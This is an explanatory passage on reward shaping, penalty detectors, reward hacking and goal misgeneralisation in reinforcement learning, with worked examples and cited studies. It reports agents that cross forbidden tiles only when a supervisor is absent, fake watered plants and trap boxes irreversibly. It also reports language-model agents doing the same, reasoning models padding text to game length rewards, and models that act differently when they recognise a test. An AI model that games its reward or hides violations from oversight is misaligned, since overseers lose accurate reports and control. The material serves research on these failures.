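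Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested this with 160 training runs in MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds. Their agent starts in one corner of a 9×9 grid and has 324 steps to reach the opposite corner. A barrier with a single opening crosses the grid. The barrier is a wall in SimpleCrossing and lava in LavaCrossing, where entering the lava ends the episode with a reward of zero. Reaching the goal earns between 0.1 and 1, with more for a faster trip. The map changes every episode. The agent sees only a square of 7×7 or 5×5 cells around it and has no memory.

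The experiments used PPO, a common training algorithm, with the same settings and changed only the reward. One potential was based on the straight-line (Euclidean) distance to the goal, another on the length of the shortest path around the obstacles. Both start at −1 and rise to 0 at the goal. The experiments also tested a potential with an extra dip next to lava, and the naive bonus, which rewards reducing the straight-line distance to the goal but does not penalise increasing it. Each combination had ten runs of 3 million steps. These are the LavaCrossing results with the 7×7 view.

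| Shaping | Average success during training | Final success | Runs that never learned | Deaths in the first 500,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 | 0.76 | 1 of 10 | 22.5% of episodes |
| Straight-line potential | 0.45 | 0.61 | 3 of 10 | 53.3% |
| Straight-line potential with a dip near lava | 0.47 | 0.64 | 1 of 10 | 56.3% |
| Shortest-path potential | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0 of 10 | 28.9% |
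| Naive bonus | 0.00 | 0.00 | 10 of 10 | 7.7% |

Khabibullaev and Dandekar preregistered the measures and statistical tests they used to compare learning speed. The shortest-path potential sped up learning on LavaCrossing with both views, although with the larger view the improvement over no shaping was only just significant ($p=0.0499$). The straight-line potential made no detectable difference there. With the naive bonus, no agent learned to reach the goal in any of the 20 runs across the two tasks. When the trained agents always took their most likely action, they looped in almost every episode.

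The death rates were not part of the preregistered tests, but the equations had predicted a rise. Both potentials are negative until the episode ends, when they jump to zero. Halfway to the goal, a step into lava therefore earns a shaping reward of about 0.5 under the straight-line potential, while the best step towards the goal earns about 0.12. Over a whole episode, the discounted shaping is the same for dying as for reaching the goal, so dying is never optimal, but an agent at the start of training has not yet learned what reaching the goal is worth. With the 5×5 view, early deaths rose even more, from 18.7% without shaping to 58.2% with the straight-line potential.

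The dip near lava did not help, as the refund would suggest. The agents with the naive bonus had the lowest death rate because they kept collecting the bonus instead of crossing the lava.

### Loops that the reward does not explain

Agents also looped without any shaping. In five of the unshaped LavaCrossing runs with the 7×7 view, Khabibullaev and Dandekar compared the final policy with a version that always took the most likely action. The original policy, which chose partly at random, died in 1.8% of episodes and ran out of time in 22.2%. The version without randomness never died, but it ran out of time in 38.0% of episodes, all of them loops. The reward gave the agent nothing for looping. Because the agent had no memory, without randomness it always took the same action when it saw the same view, so it could not leave a loop.

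The most puzzling loops appeared on SimpleCrossing with the 5×5 view. All ten runs learned the task without shaping, but three of the ten never learned it with the shortest-path potential. In those three, almost every training episode ran to the time limit, and the agent looped every time when it always took its most likely action. The theorem applied to these runs, apart from a small error that arises because the potential may not be zero when time runs out.

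Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected a side effect of the discount factor. The shaping term splits into two parts:

$$\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)=\big[\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)\big]+(\gamma-1)\,\Phi(s').$$

The part in brackets measures progress. Because the potential is negative, the other part is a small bonus, which the agent gets even when it turns on the spot or bumps into a wall. At the starting distance, the bonus is 0.01 per step, or up to 3.24 over 324 steps. These bonuses cancel out in the discounted return of a whole run, but PPO uses rescaled rewards and gives most weight to short stretches. In the three failed runs, an episode that timed out earned an undiscounted total of 2.51 to 2.77, more than the 2.11 to 2.14 for an episode that reached the goal.

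To test the explanation, they added 1 to the potential everywhere except in terminal states. This subtracts 0.01 from the reward for each ordinary step and 1 for the step that ends the episode, so the shaping reward for loitering near the goal becomes slightly negative instead of slightly positive. In the eight runs that learned, timed-out episodes received a shaping total of −0.61 to −0.85, compared with −0.10 to −0.16 for successful ones. But the other two runs still never learned. The average loop rate was 47%, compared with 41% before the change, a difference well within the noise.

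The cause is still unknown. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suggest that an agent with a small view may be unable to estimate values that depend on its position in the whole grid, or that the rescaling of rewards may be the cause. They tested neither idea. They planned the shifted potential only after seeing the loops, and ten runs per condition are too few to say much about a failure that occurs in two or three of them. All their results come from two small tasks and one PPO configuration, which they did not tune for each reward.

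### What a cost per step does to a loop

Penalising every step is the simplest way to discourage loitering, and its effect on the optimal policy is easy to calculate. If each step carries a penalty of $c$, looping for ever is worth $-c/(1-\gamma)$, which is −0.1 for the Turtlebot's penalty of 0.001 and a discount factor of 0.99.

Suppose the Turtlebot is in an awkward position where its best attempt to reach the target ends in a crash with probability $p$. The target is worth 1 and a crash −1. Ignoring the progress reward, the delay and the cost of the steps on the way, one attempt is worth

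$$(1-p)\times 1+p\times(-1)=1-2p.$$

Looping scores higher if $1-2p<-0.1$, which means the chance of a crash, $p$, is above 55%. Looping is then optimal even though its reward is negative.

The designer can raise the step cost to make looping less attractive.

| Cost per step | Value of endless looping | When looping beats one attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | −0.1 | Crash chance above 55% |
| 0.005 | −0.5 | Crash chance above 75% |
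| 0.01 | −1 | Never (it ties with a certain crash) |
| 0.02 | −2 | Never (a certain crash scores higher) |

With a penalty of 0.02, a robot that cannot reach its target loses 2 by turning on the spot forever but only 1 by driving into the nearest wall. The penalty therefore replaces turning, which was only a nuisance, with a collision. Hamilton and colleagues warned of agents that end the episode early in this way.

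The designer might respond by raising the crash penalty to 10. An attempt is then worth $1-11p$, so looping is better when the chance of a crash, $p$, is above 3/11, or about 27%. The agent no longer gains by crashing deliberately, but looping is optimal in more positions than it was with the original rewards. The value of looping also depends on the discount factor. With a step penalty of 0.001, if the designer raises the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.999 for some unrelated reason, the value of endless looping falls from −0.1 to −1.

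A penalty on every step can also cancel the gain from a badly designed bonus. The agent shuttling between two squares collects 0.118 every six steps, so a penalty of slightly more than 0.02 per step makes the loop a net loss. But the same penalty takes about 0.36 from a 20-step trip without loops, in a task where the reward is at most 1. A potential-based term that penalises retreat removes the gain from looping without changing which trips are worth making.

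A penalty only for reversals would not affect a robot that drives normally, although the agent may find a loop that the detector misses. If the agent keeps reversing at every step, a penalty of 0.02 per reversal again makes the loop worth −2, so crashing again scores higher than looping.

### From the score of a loop to the learned policy

A negative reward for looping makes looping non-optimal wherever the agent has a better option. The bicycle agent had no such penalty. It earned reward by circling, so more training would only have made it better at circling, and the designer had to change the reward.

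The loops of the Turtlebot and the unshaped MiniGrid agents are harder to remove with penalties, because looping already scored less than reaching the goal and training had still failed to find or keep the better behaviour. A larger penalty may help by widening the gap between the two scores. It helped Corsi and colleagues, although some of their policies could still break the rule against reversals. In the MiniGrid experiment with the shifted potential, penalising loitering did not detectably reduce the loops.

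Training maximises an average, so removing a rare loop also improves the result very little. Suppose a policy earns 1 for reaching the target and −2 for looping, and that it reaches the target from 999 of 1,000 starting positions but loops for ever from the other one. Fixing the loop would raise the average by 3/1,000, or 0.003. With a step cost of 0.02, saving a single step on every fifth trip would raise it by 0.004. If the position where the policy loops never comes up in training, fixing the loop would not raise the training average at all, however large the penalty.

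## How penalties are mis-specified and gamed

Even a very large penalty has no effect if nothing triggers it. A penalty depends on what a detector reports, and the report can be wrong. Let $c_t=1$ when the detector reports a violation at step $t$, and let $v_t=1$ when the agent really commits one. The designer wants to subtract $\lambda v_t$ but can only subtract $\lambda c_t$, and

$$-\lambda c_t = -\lambda v_t + \lambda\,(v_t - c_t).$$

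The agent gains $\lambda$ for every violation the detector misses and loses $\lambda$ for every false alarm, compared with the reward the designer intended. Training can therefore push the agent towards violations that go unreported and away from harmless behaviour that sets off the detector. Reward hacking is when an agent scores well on the reward as written but fails at what the designer wanted.

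### Four ways to fail

Suppose a warehouse robot loses 10 points of reward whenever a ceiling camera records it crossing a pedestrian lane, but the camera doesn't cover one corner. Crossing there saves time and incurs no penalty, so the robot learns to cross in that corner. The training record then contains no violations, although the robot may cross the lane as often as before.

Penalising harmless contact can stop a delivery robot from doing its job. If the designer penalises every contact that the bumper registers, the robot also loses reward when it pushes open a swing door. If a delivery beyond the door earns 5 and the contact incurs a penalty of 10, the best policy is never to deliver there.

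The agent may also replace the penalised behaviour with another that is just as bad. If a designer penalises the robot for standing still in an aisle, it may creep back and forth instead and block the same traffic. The detector works correctly, since the robot no longer stands still, but the designer wanted a clear aisle and penalised only one way of blocking it.

Finally, the agent can escape further penalties by ending the episode or never starting the task. If a delivery earns 5 but the robot expects to lose 8 for jolts on a rough floor, its expected return is -3, so it does better by switching itself off for a return of 0. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) explain in *AI Safety Gridworlds* that when shutdown gives a return of 0, an agent gains by avoiding it if it expects a positive return from continuing and by seeking it if it expects a negative one. Raising the penalties can therefore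 cause an agent that avoided shutdown to seek it.

### A loop detector with a window

Missed violations and false alarms are hard to reduce together. Suppose a robot moves one cell at a time on a grid, and the designer subtracts 1 from the reward whenever it enters a cell it has occupied within the last 10 steps. This penalty catches a robot shuttling between two cells but misses one circling the outer cells of a 4×4 block, because that circuit takes 12 steps.

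The same rule penalises a robot that rightly goes back to recharge. Suppose the charger is at the end of a corridor, the robot passes through the same eight cells on the way in and out, and time spent charging is not counted. On its way out, the robot re-enters the cell nearest the charger after 2 steps, the next after 4, and so on up to 16. Five of these returns fall within the 10-step window, so one recharging trip incurs a total penalty of 5.

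The designer can lengthen the window. The table adds a 30-step circuit, which is also a useless loop, and a 40-step delivery round, which the robot is supposed to repeat.

| Window | 12-step circuit | 30-step circuit | Cost of one recharging trip | 40-step delivery round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | Missed | Missed | 5 | No penalty |
| 12 steps | Caught | Missed | 6 | No penalty |
| 20 steps | Caught | Missed | 8 | No penalty |
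| 40 steps | Caught | Caught | 8 | Penalty at every step after the first round |

If a recharge allows deliveries worth 7, the trip is worth making with a window of 10 or 12 steps. With a window of 20 steps, the trip loses 1 overall, so the best policy is to let the battery run flat.

A window of $w$ steps always misses a circuit of $w+1$ steps, if the room has space for one. In a room with $N$ free cells, a window of $N$ steps misses no circuit, but it also flags robots that aren't circling. Any $N+1$ consecutive positions must include some cell twice, so every robot that keeps moving triggers the detector at least once in every $N+1$ steps.

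A better detector uses more information. For example, it might report a return to a cell only if the robot has neither delivered anything nor recharged since its last visit. The designer can then use a long window without penalising recharging trips or delivery rounds. However, this detector still penalises a robot for backing out of a dead end, and a robot that goes in circles can avoid the penalty by touching the charger once per circuit.

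### Hackable rewards

How accurate would a reward have to be before optimising it was safe? Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave a strict answer. They compare a proxy, the reward that training uses, with the true reward. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ under one and $J_2(\pi)$ its expected return under the other. The pair is hackable, relative to a given set of policies and a given environment, if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ for which

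$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

Two rewards are hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the score under one reward and lower it under the other. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable, and improving the proxy reward cannot lower the true reward.

Their main theorem concerns the set of all stochastic policies, which may choose actions at random. On this set, two rewards are unhackable only if one gives every policy the same return or both rank all policies in the same order. The second condition allows little more than rescaling the true reward and adding terms that shift every policy's return by the same amount, as potential-based shaping does.

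Suppose the agent can toss a weighted coin at the start and follow one of two policies for the whole run. Take one policy that is best under both the proxy and the true reward, and another that is worst under both. For any third policy $\pi$, under each reward, some mixture of the two earns the same return as $\pi$. If that mixture picks the best policy 60% of the time under the proxy and 80% of the time under the true reward, then a 70% mixture scores higher than $\pi$ on the proxy but lower on the true reward, so the pair of rewards is hackable. To avoid this, the two percentages must agree for every policy, which means both rewards rank all policies the same way.

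Most reinforcement-learning policies choose actions at random at each step, with probabilities that depend on the current state, rather than tossing a coin once at the start. The theorem still holds for them because expected return is a weighted sum of how often the policy takes each action in each state. Small changes in the action probabilities can shift these frequencies in every direction the environment allows. Unless the two rewards increase in exactly the same direction, some small change raises one and lowers the other. Skalse and colleagues show that considering only near-optimal policies, or only nearly deterministic ones, doesn't remove the problem, because such changes are still possible.

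The loop detector gives a simple case. Suppose the robot can deliver its parcel, shuttle between two cells or drive round the 12-step circuit.

| Behaviour | True return | Return with the loop penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver | 10 | 10 |
| Drive the 12-step circuit | 0 | 0 |
| Shuttle between two cells | 0 | −5 |

The penalty does not reverse the ranking of any of these three behaviours, but it can do so for a mixture of them. A policy that delivers one time in ten and otherwise shuttles has a true return of 1 and a penalised return of $0.1\times 10-0.9\times 5=-3.5$. Always driving the circuit scores 0 on both. Switching from the mixed policy to the circuit therefore raises the penalised return by 3.5, but the robot no longer makes any deliveries.

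### Why a hackable penalty can still be useful

Delivering is still the best policy under both rewards in this example, so a training run that found the optimum would give the designer the right robot. A hackable reward makes a switch to a worse policy possible, but training may never make that switch. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge this and call their definition "arguably too strict". It counts a policy with a low proxy return and a high true return as evidence against the proxy, even if training would almost certainly never find that policy. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) also objects that the definition is too restrictive, and argues that a good one should set a threshold for the true reward and count only results below it as reward hacking.

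A designer can also restrict the set of policies. In an example by Skalse and colleagues, a robot can clean any combination of three rooms, each worth 1, which gives eight deterministic policies. On these policies, a proxy that rewards cleaning only two of the rooms is unhackable. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. In this example, a proxy can safely omit rooms as long as they are worth no more in total than any single room it rewards.

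Skalse and colleagues also proved that an imperfect but unhackable proxy always exists for a finite set of policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a condition in this theorem, which now requires that the policies' visit counts don't all lie on one line. With only two policies, for example, any proxy that ranks one above the other either matches the true reward's ranking or reverses it, so no such proxy is both imperfect and unhackable. The theorem doesn't identify which proxy is safe. It could be useful for a robot restricted to a few routes, but a neural network in training passes through a continuous range of stochastic policies rather than a finite set.

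A guarantee against reward hacking can cover very few policies. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that a repaired proxy reward is unhackable relative to only two policies, the optimal policy for the repaired proxy and a reference policy. This means that the optimal policy cannot beat the reference on the proxy while doing worse on the true reward. The proof does not cover other policies that training might produce.

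Optimising a proxy doesn't always lead to reward hacking. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments by Pan and others in which optimising hand-built proxies did so in 5 of 9 settings. Limiting optimisation can help because the true return often rises with the proxy at first and collapses only later. But to stop training before the collapse, the designer has to measure something other than the proxy, which keeps rising throughout.

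### The boat and the gridworlds

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) presented a well-known case of reward hacking, a boat in the racing game CoastRunners, as an example of a misspecified reward. The boat was supposed to finish the race quickly but, like the bicycle agent, it did what the reward favoured instead. According to DeepMind (2020), the agent received a shaping reward for hitting green blocks along the track, and this changed the optimal policy to going in circles and hitting the same blocks repeatedly.

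Leike and colleagues built a small gridworld version of this problem, along with seven others. In each gridworld, the agent receives a reward, while a performance function hidden from the agent measures what the designers want. In the boat race, the agent earns 3 each time it enters an arrow tile clockwise. It can earn as much by stepping on and off one arrow tile as by going round the track. The performance function subtracts anticlockwise movement from clockwise movement, so stepping on and off the tile scores nothing.

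In another gridworld, a shortcut to the goal crosses a tile with a penalty of 30, which applies only when a supervisor is present, in half the episodes. The performance function subtracts 30 for every crossing, supervised or not. If the agent couldn't tell whether the supervisor was present, each crossing would carry an expected penalty of 15. Because it can tell, it crosses only when the supervisor is absent and receives no penalty.

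In a third, the agent has to water tomatoes and earns reward for every plant that looks watered. It can also step into a bucket, which makes all the plants look watered while they dry out. No penalty based on what the agent observes would detect this. In a fourth, the agent can push a box into a corner and then be unable to get it out. This lowers the performance function by 10 but doesn't change the visible reward.

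Leike and colleagues trained two standard algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, on each environment for 1 million steps with 20 random seeds, and discarded the worst quarter of the runs. In all four of these environments, both algorithms earned high rewards but scored poorly on the hidden function. The agents took the shortcut when the supervisor was away, went back and forth in the boat race, ignored what happened to the box and stood in the bucket. Leike and colleagues had expected this, since neither algorithm has any way to learn about the hidden function.

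Newer agents do some of the same things. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports hidden and observed rewards for language-model agents in these environments. In the absent supervisor environment, the observed reward averaged 25.80 and the hidden reward 12.30. If the penalty for a crossing is still 30, the agents crossed unpenalised in 45% of all episodes, or most of the episodes without a supervisor. In the box environment the gap was 9.5, close to the full penalty of 10 for a corner, so the agents must have trapped the box nearly every time. They did better in the boat race, where the hidden reward in the first three seeds was about 48, which an agent cannot earn by stepping back and forth.

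### Repetition in reasoning models

Reasoning models are language models that write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Designers often use reward shaping to influence the length of this chain, which can cause the model to produce loops of text.

Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics problems. When they rewarded it with 1 for each correct answer, its reasoning grew until it exceeded the length limit, and accuracy fell. They replaced this with a reward that also depended on length. A correct answer earned 2 if it was very short, falling to 1 near the limit. A wrong answer earned −10 if it was very short, rising to almost 0 near the limit. Reaching the limit without finishing earned −10.

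The reward was meant to make the model think for longer about hard problems. Suppose the model has a probability $p$ of being right, and writing more won't improve its chances. Answering at once has an expected reward of about $2p-10(1-p)=12p-10$, while answering just before the limit has an expected reward of about $p$. Answering at once is therefore better only if $p$ is above 10/11, or about 91%. On any harder question, the model earns more by padding its response with any text until just before the limit.

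Yeo and colleagues found that, with enough training, a model lengthened its reasoning on hard questions by repeating itself. It also used the word "alternatively" less often, which they took as a sign that it was trying fewer approaches.

They then added a repetition penalty. Whenever a sequence of 40 consecutive tokens (words or pieces of words) had already appeared in the same answer, each token in the repeat received −0.05, for a total of −2 before discounting. In a comparison of two training runs, the one with the penalty had better test results and shorter reasoning.

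The penalty worked better when its effect was concentrated near the repetition. Yeo and colleagues gave the penalty its own discount factor and left the reward for correctness undiscounted. With penalty discount factors of 1, 0.999 and 0.99, the model solved 55.7%, 58.0% and 57.8% of 500 mathematics problems, compared with 50.4% before reinforcement learning. The ranking differed on some other tests, so the best value is uncertain.

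Discounting also limits the total penalty for a long loop. With a factor of 0.99, the discounted penalties from the first repeated token onward add up to at most $0.05/(1-0.99)=5$. On a question the model can't answer, an immediate wrong answer loses 10 points, so repeating text until just before the limit still scores better. Padding with new text would score higher still. This fits Yeo and colleagues' observation that the length reward produced more repetition when the model's accuracy was low, and that they then needed a stronger penalty.

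*Gazal-R1* (2025), which describes a medical reasoning model, reports the same problem and a similar remedy. The model repeated phrases to collect a reward for length, and its developers added a penalty that applied when too few of an answer's 3-grams were unique.

These detectors flag repeated wording. A model that numbered its sentences ("Check 17", "Check 18") could repeat one short sentence indefinitely without producing the same 40-gram twice, but a model that copied out a long equation to reuse it would lose reward for sensible work. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) therefore combines an n-gram penalty with a comparison of meaning. It finds the most similar earlier sentence for each new one and penalises the new sentence if it is redundant.

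Measuring meaning matters because the wording may start to repeat only after the reasoning has stopped making progress. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) found this order in a set of looping answers, mostly from DeepSeek and Qwen models on arithmetic and recursive problems. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) describe one model that kept rederiving the same fact in different words before it got stuck repeating a single sentence.

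### Loops that come from poor learning

Pipis and colleagues tested open reasoning models on problems from a school mathematics competition, sampling 20 answers for each problem and setting. They counted an answer as looping if some 30-gram appeared at least 20 times. All the models looped when sampled with little or no randomness. The smallest of the Qwen models tested looped in 76% of answers and the largest in 37%. The 1.5-billion-parameter OpenThinker3 looped in 30% of its answers, while the larger model that produced its training examples looped in only 4%. If the small model had learned those examples perfectly, it would have looped about as rarely as the larger model, so Pipis and colleagues concluded that errors in learning were a key cause of looping.

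They showed how this can happen with a small network trained to find its way through a graph. At a junction with five branches, the training examples take the correct branch 70% of the time and return to the start 30% of the time. A network that can't tell the branches apart spreads the 70% evenly, giving each branch 14%. Returning to the start is then the most likely move, so a network that always picks the most likely move goes back every time. The trained network behaved much like this, reaching the goal in only 5.48% of cases when it always picked the most likely move. Guessing a branch would have succeeded in 20% of cases.

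Penalising this network for returning would make it choose a branch, but would give it no information about which one to choose. Discouraging repetition worked much better in a second version of the task, where the examples took each branch equally often and the network looped because of small, persistent biases. Pipis and colleagues made already visited branches slightly less likely in the examples. Without randomness, the network's success rate rose from 44% to 100%, and it never revisited a branch.

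Some designers penalise repetition without changing the trained model, by making repeated tokens less likely as it writes. These penalties involve the same trade-off between errors as the window on the grid. *LZ Penalty* (2025) argues that neither of the two standard kinds reliably stops loops without making the text worse. A method called DRY penalises tokens that would extend a repeated passage, but its search for repeats stops at certain characters, called breakers. This protects text that has to repeat itself, such as the data format JSON, but it also means DRY can miss repeats that span breakers. In the experiments in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (2026), removing every breaker eliminated the detected loops in both models tested, but the share of valid JSON fell from 31.1% to 17.8% for the Qwen model and from 26.7% to 11.1% for the Llama model.

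### Which failures a check would catch

Skalse and colleagues recommend using learned rewards to obtain a policy in a controlled setting and then validating the policy before deployment. How much this helps depends on the property the designer checks. Suppose the designer of the grid robot proves that the finished policy never enters a cell it has occupied within the last 10 steps. That proof can be correct even if the policy drives the robot around the 12-step circuit forever.

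A check on a finished policy doesn't need a window to detect a loop. If the policy and environment are both deterministic, and a complete state recurs with no delivery in between, the agent must repeat the same steps forever, as with the Turtlebot's repeated turns. This holds whether the loop takes 12 steps or 300. The penalty could not rely on this because, during training, the policy was still changing and chose some actions at random.

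Catching the other missed violations also requires changing what the check examines. A check that uses the robot's true position instead of the camera's output covers the corner outside the camera's view. A check of the supervised gridworld finds the shortcut immediately, but only if it includes the states without a supervisor.

A robot that has become too cautious passes any check for violations alone. The robot that never opens the swing door makes no forbidden contact, the one that switches itself off commits no violations afterwards, and the creeping robot never stands still. To catch these failures, the designer also needs to check a property of the task, such as whether the robot completes every delivery within 200 steps. Someone has to think of that property and state it correctly, and the specification used in a formal proof can be wrong, just as a training penalty can.

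## What training records and tests show about a learned policy

Even if the detector makes no mistakes and the penalty is large enough that every optimal policy avoids the violation, the learned policy may still commit it. Training visits only some of the states the robot could encounter, and in the others the network has to generalise, using weights that training adjusted for different states. Training also usually stops before the policy is optimal. Because the network uses the same weights in every state, an update that improves the robot's behaviour in one state can worsen it in another, even one where the robot had long since learned to behave well.

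### Penalties that never fire

A penalty gives the agent direct evidence about a failure only if the failure happens during training. Suppose a robot fails from 1 starting position in 10,000 and trains for 5,000 episodes, each from a random start. The chance that it never meets a failing start is

$$\Big(1-\frac{1}{10{,}000}\Big)^{5{,}000}\approx e^{-0.5}\approx 0.61.$$

There is therefore a 61% chance that the penalty, whatever its size, is never applied to this failure. The robot may still learn to avoid the failure by generalising from similar ones, but the designer can't tell from the penalty record whether it did. The designer would need about 30,000 episodes for a 95% chance of applying the penalty even once, and one penalty among that many episodes may change the weights very little.

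In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) found rare failures in agents that had been heavily penalised for them in training. One agent lost reward when its simulated racing car hit a wall, and the other when its simulated humanoid fell. After nearly 300,000 training episodes, a typical humanoid agent still fell about once in 110,000 episodes. At that rate, another 300,000 episodes would have provided only about three falls to learn from.

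Uesato and colleagues also compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent from different points in training. The failure rate did not fall steadily, and choosing the last version was not a reliable way to get a low one. They suggest that training did little to reduce the failure rate because the agent so rarely failed during training.

### Why the training record is not a test

Each entry in a training record describes the policy at that moment, and the policy keeps changing afterwards, so a falling penalty count is not a test of the final policy. *DreamTest* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the final policies of three agents on cases taken from their training logs.

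| Task | Cases run again | Outcomes that changed | From failure to pass | From pass to failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking a car | 4,547 | 2.0% | 71 | 20 |
| Keeping a humanoid upright | 10,658 | 7.9% | 439 | 406 |
| Driving by camera | 5,162 | 10.0% | 227 | 291 |

On the driving task, the final agent failed 12.8% of the cases, more than the 11.5% expected from the log. Some of the changes in outcome are due to chance, since the same case can turn out differently on two runs.

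Designers also tend to choose a policy by its record, so the record of the chosen policy tends to overstate its safety. Suppose training saves 20 versions of a policy, each of which fails in 2% of episodes, and the record covers 100 episodes per version. Each version has a 13% chance of recording no failures, but there is a 94% chance that at least one of the 20 will record none. A designer who picks the version with the fewest failures will therefore usually pick one with no recorded failures, although that version is no safer than the rest. Training has a similar bias because each update favours behaviour that happened to score well in recent episodes.

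A penalty can also change which states the record covers. Suppose a robot loses reward for scraping the walls of a narrow aisle and learns to take a wider one instead. The penalty count drops to zero, but the robot may steer as badly in narrow aisles as before. The designer may not discover this until a pallet blocks the wide aisle and the robot has to use the narrow one.

A policy with a high success rate can still be unsafe. Amir and colleagues kept only Turtlebot controllers that had succeeded in at least 96% of training runs, and some of these could still loop or collide. A policy may also become less safe while its success rate stays high. *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Reinforcement Learning Models using Semi-Formal Verification* (Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli, 2020) describes this happening late in training, as a robot learned shorter paths that passed closer to obstacles.

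An agent can pass every case that once triggered a penalty and still fail in others. Uesato and colleagues tested their agents from the starting conditions that had led to failures in training. One of the five humanoid agents now handled all of these conditions but still fell from others.

### What a clean test shows

A better approach is to freeze the policy and run it on fresh cases that played no part in training it or choosing it. Suppose it fails each trial with an unknown probability $p$. The chance of no failures in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$, which shrinks as $p$ grows. It reaches 5% when

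$$p = 1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

This value of $p$ is the upper bound on the failure probability at 95% confidence. A policy that failed more often than this would pass all $n$ trials less than 5% of the time. (This is not the same as a 95% chance that the policy is within the bound, which would also depend on how likely the designer thought each failure rate was before the test.)

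Zero failures in 48 trials are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 6%, and zero in 100 with a rate of up to about 3%. The five Particle World agents all had collision rates below 1%, well within that second bound, so it was unsurprising that they had no collisions in 100 random trials.

Bounding the failure rate at one in a million takes about 3 million trials without a failure. If one of $n$ trials fails, the bound rises to about $4.7/n$. If the designer then retrains the network to fix the problem, the count restarts from zero.

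The bound applies to each trip, so the number of collisions it allows depends on how often the robot runs. After 1,000 trips without a collision, the collision rate could still be 0.3% per trip. A robot that makes 100 trips a day could then hit something about every three days.

Uesato and colleagues give the example of a car company for which one crash outweighs the benefits of 100 million miles of faultless driving. The company therefore needs a crash rate below one in 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its cars meet this requirement, it would have to drive them about 300 million miles without a crash.

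The bound assumes that the policy stays fixed, the trials are independent, the tester notices every failure, and the test cases come from the same distribution as the cases the robot will meet in use. If the layout of a room decides the outcome, for example, twenty trials in each of five rooms count as only five independent trials, which are consistent with a failure rate of up to 45%. A language model that behaves differently when it recognises a test violates the assumption about the distribution.

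A new building can also make that assumption false. Suppose a robot drives into every glass wall it meets, and 1 test room in 1,000 has one. It fails 0.1% of trials in testing, so it has a 37% chance of passing 1,000 in a row. In an office where one room in five has a glass wall, it fails 20% of the time.

In general, if no case is more than $k$ times as common in use as in testing, the failure rate in use is at most $k$ times the failure rate in testing. In this example $k$ is 200. A test of 1,000 trials without a failure gives a bound of 0.3% in testing and therefore 60% in use, which is valid but too high to be useful. If the test rooms had no glass walls, no value of $k$ would be large enough, and the test would give no bound for the office.

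The choice of test cases affects the measured failure rate even within one simulator. The driving agent that failed 12.8% of the cases from its training log averaged less than one failure in 50 random trials on new tracks, presumably because the logged tracks were harder.

### A correct reward and the wrong aim

In a new environment, an agent may keep its skills but use them to pursue the wrong goal, which is called goal misgeneralisation. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a video game in which the agent has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When Langosco and colleagues put it in random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles but usually ignored the coin and ran to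 the end.

The CoinRun agent's reward was correct, but "reach the coin" and "go to the right" earned the same reward on every training level, so the reward did not favour either one. This was not reward hacking, because the agent scored poorly even on the reward as written once the coin had moved.

In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. The training target was both yellow and a line, so the reward was the same whether the designer wanted the agent to seek lines or yellow things.

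It can be hard to find out which goal an agent has learned. The CoinRun agent trained alongside a second network, the critic, which estimated how much reward to expect from each state. The critic gave a high value to the end of the level whether or not the coin was there, and its estimate peaked just in front of the end wall. When Langosco and colleagues made that wall passable, the agent ran through it in all 114 cases. Someone using the critic's estimates to infer the agent's goal would have expected it to stop at the wall.

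A penalty can also teach an agent to avoid the wrong thing. Suppose a delivery robot is penalised for driving over wet floor, and every wet patch in training has a yellow sign beside it. The robot may learn to avoid yellow signs instead of water. It would then have a perfect record in training and in any test that used the signs, but it would drive over wet floor that had no sign.

The obvious remedy is to train on cases where the two goals require different behaviour. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. But Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, proved that such levels can be too rare to help.

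Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and a share $\alpha$ of the training levels distinguish the right goal from the wrong one. A policy that pursues the wrong goal everywhere loses at most 1 on each distinguishing level and nothing on the others, so its average return is within $\alpha$ of the best possible. Suppose also that training may stop at any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best. If $\alpha\le\varepsilon$, it may stop at this one. If distinguishing levels make up a share $\beta$ of the levels in deployment, and pursuing the wrong goal can lose more than $C$ on each, the policy may lose more than $\beta C$ on average. With $\alpha=\varepsilon=0.01$, $\beta=1$ and $C=0.5$, a policy within 0.01 of the best in training can lose more than half the available return in deployment. The theorem shows that such a policy exists, but not how often training will find it.

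Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in a maze, where the cheese was usually in the top-left corner. With standard training, the mouse learned to go to the corner instead of the cheese unless the cheese was elsewhere in at least about 10% of the training levels. In a second maze, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, exceptions in 1% of levels were enough. The 2% that worked in CoinRun therefore does not apply to every environment.

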